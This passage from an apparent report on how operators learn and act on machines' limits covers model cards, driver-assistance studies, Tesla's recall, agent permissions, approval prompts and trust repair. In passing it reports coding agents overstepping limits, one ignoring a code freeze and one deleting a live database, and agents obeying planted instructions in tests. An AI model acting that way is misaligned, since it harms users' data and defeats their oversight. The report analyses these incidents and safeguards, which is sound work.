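AI developers publish documents that serve partly as manuals. In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document to accompany a trained model. It covers the model's intended and out-of-scope uses, how well it performed in tests and for which groups of people, and any cautions. A system card covers a product more broadly, including its safeguards and how it behaved in safety tests. For a software agent, it may include how often the agent followed planted instructions in those tests.

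Such a figure can help someone choose between agents, but an operator cannot use it to predict which documents will cause trouble. Test conditions may also differ from the operator's own. Even if an agent resists planted instructions in 99% of tests, an attacker who can keep trying may still find an instruction that works.

The card also can't describe everything an operator later connects to the model. The PocketOS deletion depended on a powerful access key and on where Railway kept the backups, and a card for Claude couldn't have listed either. To learn what that agent could do, Crane would have needed documents from at least three companies and would have had to work out how their products interacted.

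Many model cards leave out limits. In 2024 Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the sections on limitations and evaluation much less consistently than the section on training. When the researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had sparse ones or none, downloads rose moderately.

The rise suggests that a card can affect which model people choose. It is weak evidence that anyone read about the limits, since a long card may just make a model look better maintained. Most people who use a chatbot or a coding agent never visit a download page, and some system cards are more than a hundred pages long. Researchers could test directly whether a card teaches people an agent's limits by asking operators to predict its failures with and without the card, and then watching which tasks they give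 it.

### Being told about failures and living through them

Training can let people see a machine fail instead of only reading that it might. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey compared the two in a 2008 study of 24 people running a simulated process plant. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and participants could check its advice against the plant's readings. Some were only warned that the aid could be wrong, while others also saw it make a few wrong diagnoses during training. The second group later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, but still not always enough to verify it.

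One reason may be that a warning informs people but doesn't give them a habit of checking. Someone who has caught a wrong diagnosis has practised looking at the readings and learned what the error looks like. McNeill, the Tesla president who drove past his exits, knew that he was not supposed to read email on Autopilot.

But drivers learn from experience mainly about the failures that occur. Many regular users surveyed by Mueller and colleagues had needed to take over suddenly because their car did something unexpected, IIHS reports, but large shares of Super Cruise and Autopilot users still felt comfortable not watching the road. In Singer and Jenness's experiment, many of the differences between the two groups persisted after the drive, and some grew, even though every driver had experienced a failure. Losing automatic steering on a difficult stretch of highway would not have taught them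 that the car could not respond to a construction worker. Thirty miles in which it mostly drove well may even have strengthened their belief that it could.

Training on what a car's displays mean had similarly mixed effects. IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from the driver's seat of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz and asked whether its speed control and lane-centering features were active. Half of them first had a short orientation to the icons. Many trained participants could tell when lane centering was inactive, while most untrained participants struggled. Even trained participants often could not explain why the feature had stopped. Most people in both groups also had difficulty when the car had not detected a vehicle ahead because that vehicle was still out of range. A driver who does not know that faded lane markings caused the steering to stop cannot predict where it will happen next,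 even if they know it has stopped and can take the wheel.

Earlier experience with a different machine can also undo good instructions. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which drivers who first used a more capable system then trusted other systems just as much, even though those might be less capable. A driver who rents an unfamiliar car may therefore need to unlearn trust developed in another car before learning the rental's limits.

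### How long the lesson lasts

Operators can forget even a well-taught limit if they never encounter it. In 2013 Beggiato and Krems had 51 people drive a simulator three times over six weeks with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Participants first read descriptions of the system that varied in accuracy and completeness. Those who encountered problems their description had left out lost trust and did not regain it, while problems people already knew about did not reduce trust when they occurred. But participants tended to forget limits they had read about and never experienced.

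Forgetting is most dangerous for rare failures. Suppose a driver learns at the dealership that the car may not brake for a stopped lorry, but doesn't encounter one in their lane for two years. By then, the driver has become used to letting the car brake. Mild failures might remind the driver of the limit, but a well-made system has few of them. People who use more reliable systems can therefore need more refresher training, even though it seems less necessary.

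Airline pilots regularly rehearse failures in simulators that most of them will never face in flight. Drivers have no comparable requirement. Kahn and colleagues note that drivers sometimes learn about new features only from the written notes in a software update, with no exam or certification. Regular training also does not help if it teaches the wrong lesson, as it did when the Patriot crews of 2003 were trained to trust their system.

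Training drivers for cyberattacks has shown promise in a driving simulator. *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks* describes an experiment that randomly assigned drivers to a training or placebo programme, then exposed them to simulated attacks on an automated car. The training followed the 3M method (mistakes, mitigation and mastery), in which people first make mistakes in a safe setting, then learn and practise how to avoid them. Trained drivers looked more often at information relevant to the attack and controlled the car more steadily than drivers in the placebo group.

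The placebo programme matters because any session about driving might make people more alert for a while. Steadier control is useful whether drivers face an attack or a fault. The effect of the same training in ordinary traffic is harder to predict because almost every odd event there will be a fault. If the training made drivers quicker to suspect an attack, it could have the same drawback as a detector with many false alarms. A fair test would include ordinary faults and count how often trained drivers mistook them for attacks.

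Research on phishing emails gives some idea of how long the effects of such training might last. Reinheimer and colleagues reported in 2020 that employees of a German public agency were still better at recognising phishing emails four months after a training programme, but that after six months the improvement was no longer significant. Attacks on cars or drones are much rarer than phishing emails, so operators would have fewer chances to practise and might forget sooner. But a frightening few minutes in a simulator may be more memorable than a lesson about email.

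### What the law requires companies to say

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates two offences that restrict what companies can tell people about a vehicle's ability to drive itself. Section 78 lets ministers reserve certain words or symbols for vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving, and makes it an offence for a business to use them to promote other vehicles. Section 79 makes it an offence to promote a vehicle in a way likely to confuse its users about whether it can drive itself safely and legally.

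The second offence could cover accurate statements that leave a false impression, like those in Singer and Jenness's AutonoDrive material. It could also cover new suggestive names, which companies can usually think of to get around a list of banned words. Neither offence applies until ministers bring it into force, and in June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

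While the UK offences restrict what companies may imply, Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply clear instructions covering each system's capabilities and limitations. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and the known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, in which it may perform worse or create risks. They must also describe the human oversight measures.

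Article 13 would not have helped in most of the accidents described earlier. The Act leaves cars mainly to separate vehicle rules and excludes purely military systems. A general coding agent such as Replit's would not normally count as high-risk, a category that includes AI used in hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. Even where Article 13 applies, a provider can meet the duty to provide instructions without showing that anyone understood them.

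Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 13 was to apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. If the postponement is adopted, a company that sells hiring software may not have to comply in late 2026.

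## Can a machine show or enforce its limits while it works?

Operators usually get instructions long before they need them. A driver who learned two years ago that the car might not brake for a stopped lorry would benefit more from a reminder as the car approaches one. A display can show how close the machine is to its limits, and some machines can estimate their own chance of success. Designers can also build in a usage control, which stops or restricts use outside the operating domain or without proper supervision.

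### Putting the limit on a screen

Adaptive cruise control can brake only so hard, and it depends on a sensor that may fail in rain. A driver who sees only the set speed cannot tell how close the system is to either limit. In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Seppelt and Lee (2007) designed a display that changed continuously with time headway (the gap to the car in front divided by the driver's speed), range rate (how fast the gap is changing) and time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed).

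A car travelling at 25 metres a second, 50 metres behind another, has a headway of 2 seconds. If the car in front slows to 20 metres a second, the time to collision is 10 seconds. If it slows to 15, the time to collision is 5 seconds, although the headway at that moment is still 2 seconds. A driver who watched only the gap would notice the danger later than one who watched the time to collision.

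In a driving simulator, Seppelt and Lee made the cruise control reach its braking limit in traffic and made its sensor fail in rain. In traffic, drivers with the display were better at switching the system off before problems arose. When it reached its braking limit, they braked faster and more consistently, and none of them crashed. The evidence that the display helped drivers rely on the system appropriately came mainly from traffic rather than rain, and a display is less useful when the sensor that supplies it has failed.

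Ordinary alerts can make drivers act without teaching them what the system's limits are. In a simulator study of early buyers of adaptive cruise control, NHTSA found that all but one driver responded to alerts when a critical event exceeded the system's limits. But only two drivers understood that the system in their own car did not detect stopped vehicles. A system cannot alert a driver to a vehicle it does not detect, so responding quickly to alerts would not protect a driver from that limit.

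A wrong diagnosis of icing can be worse for pilots than none, because ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both cause a stall but call for roughly opposite responses. In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 simulated approaches with an aid that diagnosed icing. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw a continually updated measure of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls, estimated the aid's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response if that response was not working.

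An aid that reports its confidence as it changes is more useful than one that reports only its overall accuracy. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time, and a pilot working alone is right 75% of the time. Knowing only these figures, the pilot should always follow the aid. But suppose the aid has high confidence on half of the flights and is right on 95% of them, and has low confidence on the other half and is right on 65% of them. A pilot who follows it only when its confidence is high will be right 85% of the time instead of 80% (0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 75%).

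### What drivers do with the information

Helldin and colleagues tested a similar display on 59 Swedish drivers in 2013. The simulated car drove itself through snow and continuously showed one group how well it could cope. These drivers took control faster when necessary, but spent more time looking away from the road. They also reported trusting the car less than the other drivers did.

People who trusted the car less watched the road less, possibly because they relied on the display to tell them when to look up. That is efficient while the display works, but if it misses a problem, a driver who is looking elsewhere may be in more danger than one who never had the display. A fair test of such a display should therefore include occasions when it is wrong.

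Displays also take attention. In a 2019 driving-simulator study, Kunze and colleagues found that showing a car's uncertainty led to safer takeovers but increased drivers' workload and interfered with their visual side task. *Detection of new in-path targets by drivers using Stop & Go Adaptive Cruise Control* compared three displays, of which only a radar-like one showed where the detected vehicles were. Drivers noticed more changes with it than with the simpler icons, but their workload was higher.

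The US Army found no such increase in workload. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) had 45 students monitor a simulated ground vehicle travelling with soldiers. One group saw icons for the vehicle's current resources, such as its battery and communications. A second group also saw coloured zones marking areas that could help or hinder the vehicle, such as rough ground or places where shelling was possible. A third group also saw the vehicle's projected resources at the end of its route, and the opacity of the zones showed how certain the information was.

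Average workload, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 38 in the first group, 37 in the second and 41 in the third. These differences were not significant, but each group had only 15 students and individual scores varied widely. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the missing experiment on attacks, a study of this size could reliably detect only a difference of about 17 points or more. The students also only had to watch the display and answer questions, so the extra information did not compete with a demanding task.

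Nobody in the third group named the uncertainty markings or the predicted resources when asked which parts of the display they had used or found useful. Twelve of the 15 named the icons for current resources, which the simplest display also had. Trust rose from 57 to 61 in the second group and fell slightly in the other two, though no pair of groups differed significantly. Boyce and colleagues describe the results as better suited to a pilot study.

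The experiment does not show whether people would rely on the vehicle more sensibly, because the students never had to decide whether to take over. The uncertainty was also about the surroundings rather than the vehicle's competence, so a soldier might know that a patch of ground is probably rough without knowing whether the vehicle can cross it.

A live display is useless if the operator has no connection to the machine. Johnson (2016), in *Using a Functional Architecture to Identify Human-Automation Trust Needs and Design Requirements*, considers an unmanned aircraft that identifies ships at sea, beyond radio contact. A helicopter crew doing this job can mention any doubts when it reports back, but the unmanned aircraft would need to record its uncertainty with each identification. Johnson argues that engineers should work out such needs before they design the system in detail, because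 a screen added at the end cannot show information the aircraft was not designed to record.

### Machines that assess their own competence

A display of confidence can be no more accurate than the estimate behind it. In 2015, Hutchins and colleagues proposed a way for autonomous systems to assess their own competency boundaries, the points beyond which they are unlikely to perform well. The method assesses sensing, planning and acting separately.

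This separation would help the operator of the bridge drone. Suppose the drone has a 40% chance of seeing the bearing clearly, a 95% chance of planning a good approach and a 98% chance of holding position in the wind. If the three are independent, its overall chance of success is about 37%. The operator can tell from the three separate figures, but not from the 37% alone, that the problem is the fog and that it makes more sense to wait for it to lift than for the wind to drop.

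*Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018) surveys such methods as "assurances", meaning any property or behaviour of a machine that can raise or lower a user's trust. It sorts algorithms designed to affect trust into seven classes, from integral to supplemental. An integral assurance affects how the machine does its job, as when a drone's planning software makes it slow down in mist. A supplemental one, such as a confidence bar added to the screen, doesn't. The bar's makers need to check that it reflects what the drone's software is doing.

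Israelsen and Ahmed also distinguish "telling" assurances, which are the same for everyone, from "tutoring" ones, which adapt to the user's experience. They argue that designers should calibrate users' behaviour rather than their reported trust, since feedback can raise reported trust without a matching change in behaviour.

Drivers already depend on cars to detect poor visibility. In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) upgraded an investigation of Tesla's driving software to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. The agency is examining an updated system for detecting degraded visibility, including how well it works and what warnings drivers get, along with six recent incidents that may be related. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), Tesla received extra time in August to answer some of the regulator's questions.

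Detecting poor visibility is hard because software that relies on camera images has to distinguish an empty road from one the camera cannot see clearly. If it mistakes an obscured road for an empty one, its confidence may be highest in poor visibility. The driver may also get the warning too late to act on it.

Language models can show a limit more simply, by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses factual questions to measure how often they do. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses instead of declining when it can't answer correctly. In autumn 2026 the rates for leading models ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, had a rate of 50%.

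These figures measure how often a model guesses on the questions it doesn't answer correctly, not the share of its answers that are wrong. Two models might each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the first guesses on 59% of the other 40, it gives about 24 wrong answers, which is 28% of all its answers. If the second guesses on 4% of them, it gives fewer than two wrong answers, or about 3% of its total. The two models know the same amount, but a user can rely far more on an answer from the second.

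A model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero, so a low rate alone does not make a model useful. The test also covers facts rather than tasks. An agent that admits it does not know a date may still start a database migration it cannot finish. The earlier finding that models overestimated their ability to complete tasks is a reason to test separately whether they recognize such limits.

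### When the machine's own report is compromised

Self-assessment is least dependable when someone has interfered with the machine. A drone that receives false position data may correctly report that its motors, battery and software are all working and that, according to its measurements, it has reached its target. If an attacker controls the software that writes the report, even the battery reading could be false.

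Stuxnet, an attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, became public in 2010. Ralph Langner's 2013 analysis, *To Kill a Centrifuge*, describes how operators saw normal readings while the attack was damaging their centrifuges. Watching the screens more carefully would not have helped, because the attackers had also compromised the screens.

Suppose that out of 1,000 drone flights, 20 have a fault and another is under attack. A self-check before each flight detects 95% of faults, never raises a false alarm and misses every attack. It reports 981 flights as healthy, including one with a fault and the one under attack. The risk of a problem is about 0.2% among these flights, compared with 2.1% among all flights. But attacks make up half of the problems the self-check misses, up from one in 21 of all problems, and that share would grow if it detected more faults.

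In *Assured Autonomy*, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) give a more general reason for caution, which is that autonomous systems inherit the weaknesses of the open-source software and many suppliers' parts they are built from. An argument that a system is safe holds only under its stated assumptions, including those about possible attacks, so Topcu and colleagues want developers to state what the argument does not guarantee. A drone that reports itself "healthy" could similarly add that it has checked its motors and battery but has no independent confirmation of its position. That confirmation has to come from outside the suspect system, such as from a second tracking system or an activity log that a software agent cannot alter.

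### What Tesla changed after the recall

If operators ignore or never see a warning, a usage control may still prevent harm. NHTSA argued when it closed its Autopilot investigation that Level 2 cars need controls suited to both the system's design and drivers' expectations. The recall of December 2023, numbered 23V838, was Tesla's attempt to provide them. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

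| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers lose track of what is switched on | An optional setting in which accidentally overriding Autosteer also cancels cruise control, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls, such as traffic lights |
| Drivers stop supervising as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after they switch it on |
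| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced switch-offs, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
| Alerts are hard to notice | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

The second change did not confine Autopilot to highways, so drivers could still use it where it was less suitable. The first change was off by default in cars already on the road, and test drivers could switch it on or off while driving. An optional control may do little for the drivers who most need it, because those who don't know about mode confusion have no reason to look for the setting.

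The regulator opened a query into the recall on 25 April 2024, the same day it closed the original investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update, none with reported injuries. In nine, the front of the car hit something in its path. Six involved poor grip, and five followed an accidental override of Autosteer. These shares (45%, 30% and 25%) nearly match those in the original 467 crashes (45%, 31% and 24%).

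The similarity would make sense if the update had done nothing or if it had reduced all three kinds of crash equally. Twenty crashes are also too few to rule out a change in the mix. To tell whether the update reduced crashes, investigators need to know how far people drove on Autopilot with and without it. NHTSA asked Tesla for these distances week by week. It also reported that when testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between updated and older cars in when the warnings began.

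Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy". By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is nearly 99%, an excellent rate for a recall, but it doesn't show whether drivers pay more attention. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion about that.

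### Watching the driver

Most Level 2 systems check the driver's attention by sensing hands on the wheel, tracking the face or eyes with a camera, or both. In 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 such systems and found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

Drivers respond to attention alerts, but not always as designers hope. A 2024 study by IIHS and the MIT AgeLab followed 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for about a month. They covered about 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. Roughly half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to register. Most warnings stopped at the first stage, and more serious ones became rarer as drivers gained experience.

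Although serious warnings fell, the recordings suggest that drivers had not become more attentive. As the weeks went by, they were more likely to look away, do something else or take both hands off the wheel around the time of a warning. They had learned what the system required and how soon they could go back to what they were doing. With only 14 drivers and one model of car, the study cannot show how common this is, but it does show why a company should not judge an alert by how quickly it stops.

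Drivers who keep their eyes on the road may still fail to act. Victor and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. Then a vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and some drivers had also received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Yet 21 of 76 hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the automation to handle it. A camera can detect where drivers look, but not whether they understand that the car will not stop.

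### Restricting where a machine works

Geographic limits do not depend on the driver's attention. Cadillac's Super Cruise works only on roads its maker has mapped and approved, so a driver cannot switch it on on a country lane. After the fatal Autopilot crash of 2016, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit their systems to the conditions they had designed them for. Carmakers can use a map to limit a system to certain types of road, but the map does not show temporary conditions such as a wet surface.

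A narrow domain can also make failures less harmful without making them rare, because a software error that could kill people on a highway may cause only minor damage in a parking area. Tesla's Actually Smart Summon lets owners use a phone to move a car short distances in parking areas and on private property. NHTSA knew of about 100 crashes but no injuries, and closed its investigation after finding mainly minor damage at low speed, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

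Driverless taxis have nobody at the wheel to warn, so restricting where or when they drive is one of the few options left after a failure. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Fortune reported that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the US for the second time that year. The company said nobody was hurt and no cars collided. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

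The pause covered all freeway driving, although the cars had misjudged a construction closure and most miles of freeway have none. A freeway ban is easy to enforce and check, while avoiding only unexpected closures would require the car to recognise the situation it had mishandled. But passengers lose many rides that would have gone well. City streets have roadworks too, so the pause removed the risk at freeway speeds without necessarily fixing its cause.

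### Permissions and approval prompts

A software agent's limits are set by its permissions rather than by a map. An agent with read-only access to a customer database cannot delete the records, even if it misunderstands its task. A written instruction to leave the database alone is weaker, as Lemkin found when Replit's agent ignored a code freeze. Permissions enforced by separate software can also limit the damage from planted instructions, as long as the agent cannot change them.

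Many coding agents also ask for approval before they run a command or edit a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these prompts. Most of the requests were probably harmless, and a careful user should approve those, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people click without reading.

Two users can approve the same share of requests but differ in how many harmful ones they catch. Someone who approves 93% of 1,000 requests refuses 70. If five of the 1,000 would do harm, a careful user could refuse all five, while a user who refused requests at random would approve all five about 70% of the time (0.93 to the fifth power). Researchers could tell these users apart by adding harmless test requests that look dangerous and counting how many each user refuses.

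People may also stop approving individual steps as they gain experience. In a separate 2026 analysis, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching and stepping in. This can be sensible when steps are easy to undo, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which left little time to interrupt.

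One remedy is to ask the user for approval less often. Anthropic reported in 2025 that approval prompts fell by 84% in its own use when the agent worked in a sandbox, which set fixed limits on the files and internet addresses it could reach. The agent needed no approval for steps inside those limits. In 2026 Anthropic added software that approves or blocks risky actions in the user's place. In its tests, the software blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user asked.

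A prompt also has to give the operator enough information to decide. "Delete this volume?" would not have helped Crane much unless it added that the volume held the live database and would be deleted immediately. The agent could not have been the only source of that information, because it had wrongly guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. The hosting company's software could have supplied those details.

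### Showing a limit or enforcing it

Strict controls can lead people to give up a useful machine or get around its safeguards. IIHS researchers checked cars brought to dealerships for service and found front crash prevention switched on in 93% but lane departure systems in only 51%. Some drivers presumably found the lane warnings annoying. In 2018 NHTSA told a company to stop selling a device that silenced Autopilot's reminders to hold the wheel, so at least some owners were willing to pay to avoid the reminders.

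Other drivers keep using systems with strict controls. In the IIHS survey published in 2022, about four in ten regular users of Super Cruise and Autopilot said that the system had at some point switched off during a drive and would not restart. The survey did not include anyone who had given up in frustration, so its results cannot show how much disuse such controls cause.

The harm from disuse also depends on what people do instead. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. A driver who gives it up but keeps automatic emergency braking may therefore lose convenience rather than safety. Waymo's freeway pause could be more harmful. The company calculates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, so passengers who switch to ordinary taxis might be less safe.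 That figure covers all of Waymo's driving, so it does not show how the cars compare on freeways.

The bridge drone can illustrate the choice between a warning and a lock. As before, it gets the right picture on 95% of flights in clear air and 40% in fog. Out of 1,000 jobs, 100 are in fog. A sensor detects the fog on 90 of those jobs and wrongly reports fog on 90 of the 900 clear ones. A lock would cancel all 180 flights. With a warning, the operator decides, and cancels 70% of the foggy flights and 20% of the clear ones for which the sensor reports fog. Compared with flying every time, the results are:

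| Design | Good pictures lost | Failed flights avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | about 122 | about 59 |
| Warning | about 42 | about 39 |

Replacing the warning with a lock avoids about 20 more failures but loses about 79 more good pictures. The lock is therefore better only if the harm from a failed flight is more than four times the value of a good picture. That may well be true where the drone could hit someone, but not where a failure only means repeating the flight the next day.

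The warning works well in this example because the operator can often see that the sensor is wrong. If the bridge is a kilometre away and out of sight, the operator may cancel 70% of flights after a warning, whether or not it is correct. The warning then has 70% of the lock's benefits and 70% of its drawbacks, so the lock is better whenever its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Leaving the decision to the operator helps only when the operator has information the machine lacks and time to use it.

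## What restores justified trust after a failure or an attack?

Trust often recovers by itself once a machine works properly again. Researchers use the term "trust repair" for deliberate attempts to raise it, whether by the company behind the machine or by the machine itself. These attempts help the operator only if the regained trust is justified.

### The main responses

Esterwood and Robert (2022) identify apologies, explanations, denials and promises as the four usual forms of trust repair. Suppose the bridge drone has photographed the wrong piece of steel in fog. An apology would express regret and accept responsibility. An explanation would give the cause, that the drone steers by camera. A denial would reject responsibility, perhaps by blaming the operator's coordinates, and a promise would commit the makers to doing better. The makers could also fix the drone and demonstrate the fix,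 for example by showing that it now turns back when its camera can't see the bridge.

According to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), researchers think that apologies work by encouraging forgiveness, while explanations work by informing people. Real responses often combine several forms of trust repair. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts of an apology, including an explanation, an offer of repair and a promise that the failure will not happen again. Experiments on apologies may therefore have tested quite different messages.

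### Mistakes and dishonesty

Among people, the best response seems to depend on the kind of failure. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked 200 students to play a manager hiring a tax accountant. In a filmed interview, the recruiter told the applicant that references from her last employer accused her of understating a client's income on a tax return. In one version she had not known the tax rules well enough, and in the other she had done it deliberately. She then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

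An apology generally worked better than a denial when a job applicant was accused of ignorance, and a denial worked better when she was accused of deliberate cheating. This pattern appeared in students' ratings of her integrity and in their willingness to hire her and give her responsibilities, but not in their ratings of her competence or their general willingness to take a risk on her.

Kim and colleagues argue that people interpret mistakes and cheating differently. Even a good accountant makes mistakes, so admitting to one does little harm to trust, and the apology also signals that the accountant will do better. But people assume that only a dishonest accountant cheats, so admitting to cheating does lasting damage.

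In a second experiment, 444 students also learned that a state accountancy board had found the applicant guilty or innocent. The pattern held, but students trusted her less when the board's finding contradicted what she had said. The exception was that, on most measures, students who learned she had cheated and lied about it trusted her almost as much as those who learned she had cheated and admitted it. A company that took the finding on denial as advice could therefore profit from deceiving its customers. Kim and colleagues suggest that managers may need to reward honesty more strongly.

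Neither an apology nor a denial repaired trust completely. Ratings after either one were generally still lower than those a separate group of 71 students had given before hearing the accusation. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) found silence a poor response to both kinds of accusation, because it neither disputes guilt nor signals improvement.

Later studies give denial less support. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* reports an experiment with 368 people on a company's ethical failure. An apology had an advantage over an excuse or a refusal because people found it more credible, but it also had a drawback. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that a robot's denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did, whether the failure concerned competence or integrity.

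### Which kind of failure is an attack?

An attacker who feeds the bridge drone false position data acts in bad faith, but the drone's makers may only have failed to protect it, which is closer to a failure of competence. Their failure becomes one of integrity if they hid a known weakness or if they conceal the attack afterwards.

One study of websites fits this distinction. *Not All Privacy Losses Cost the Same* (Bansal, Hansen and Chen, 2012) found that users lost significantly more trust in a site that had deliberately shared their data than in one that unknown hackers had broken into, although both incidents exposed the same number of accounts. But the study compared hacking with misconduct rather than with an accident, so it does not show that people treat a hack as an ordinary mistake.

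A drone that follows false data is harder to classify than the company, because it has neither made an error of its own nor chosen to work against its operator. The classification matters because, in *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), explaining a failure as an error repaired every measured aspect of trustworthiness, while explaining it as a choice repaired only perceptions of ability. The results were the same for human and robot partners.

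Esterwood and Robert's 2022 review describes a third possibility, a violation of benevolence, which could include a robot acting directly against what a person wants. An attacked machine might look like this to its operator. The review notes that robot researchers had not explicitly examined such violations, so the category that may best fit an attack had the least evidence.

Experimental results also conflict on whether a robot should blame an outside cause. *When Robots Say No* summarises a navigation study by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's instructions. Blaming external factors repaired trust best, and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it least. But *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports other experiments in which an apology that accepted responsibility worked better than a denial, and denial could be worse than no response.

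A company can name an outside cause without denying responsibility. The drone's makers could truthfully explain that someone sent false position data and also admit that they should have built the drone to detect it. They also have a practical reason to be accurate, because in Kim and colleagues' second experiment, trust generally fell when later evidence contradicted the first response. After an attack, that evidence might come from the drone's logs.

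### Should machines repair trust themselves?

De Visser, Pak and Shaw (2018), in *From 'automation' to 'autonomy'*, propose that designers give autonomous systems the ability to build and actively repair trust. They argue that people's relationships with such systems are becoming more like those with other people than those with tools. A machine with this ability would respond to a failure instead of leaving the operator to guess what had happened.

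This could be useful when the operator is far from help and only the machine has a record of the failure. But the comparison with people has a weakness. According to Kim and colleagues, a person's apology helps partly because it signals an intention to change. If a drone displays "sorry" and flies with the same software the next day, its operator has no reason to expect a better result in fog.

Tests with robots only modestly support the proposal. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, found that a robot's apology repaired trust in three earlier studies but not in three others. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and you are out!*, then tested repeated failures by a robot. University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023) reports that 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes and responded to them with an apology, a denial, an explanation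 or a promise.

After a robot had made three mistakes, no apology, explanation, promise or denial fully restored its trustworthiness in people's eyes. Apologies, explanations and promises restored belief in its benevolence, but not in its ability or integrity. Denials were consistently the least effective. People's doubts about its ability may be justified, because it had failed three times. Esterwood advised that robots should master a new task before trying to repair trust.

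Promising to improve after a failure is risky. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) describes an experiment in which people lost more trust in a robot when it promised to improve and then failed again than when it offered no response. The broken promise disappointed them in addition to the failure itself.

The broadest evidence comes from a 2025 meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert, which pooled 22 robot studies with 3,763 participants in total and compared each response with no repair. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was very small. Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful" (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). One possible reason is that trust partly recovers without help, which leaves less for an apology to add.

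In *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, Pak and Rovira (2023) suggest another reason why results vary. They treat trust repair as persuasion, which can work by two routes. On the central route, a person thinks through substantive information, such as why the drone failed. On the peripheral route, the person responds to a simple cue, such as an expression of regret. They predict that trust regained by the central route will last longer, and that repeating a message will strengthen its effect on the central route but weaken it on the peripheral one.

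The route a person takes also depends on their circumstances. Pak and Rovira imagine a self-driving car that swerves to avoid a pothole and then apologises without giving a reason. A passenger who saw the pothole knows why the car swerved, while one who was reading can only accept or reject the apology. Tired or busy operators may likewise get little from a good explanation. The model is still mainly a proposal, because the studies Pak and Rovira reviewed did not report people's motivation or abilities, and many measured trust only after the repair.

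Actions may restore more trust than words alone. In an online experiment reported in *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), compensation was the most effective response to a robot's repeated violations. It increased trust and willingness to work with the robot again. *Oops, I Did It Again* cites research in which people trusted a robot more when it tried to repair its failure than when it did nothing, even if the repair was imperfect. But compensation, such as the refund that Replit's chief executive promised Lemkin, does not make another failure less likely.

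### A company's response to a hacked car

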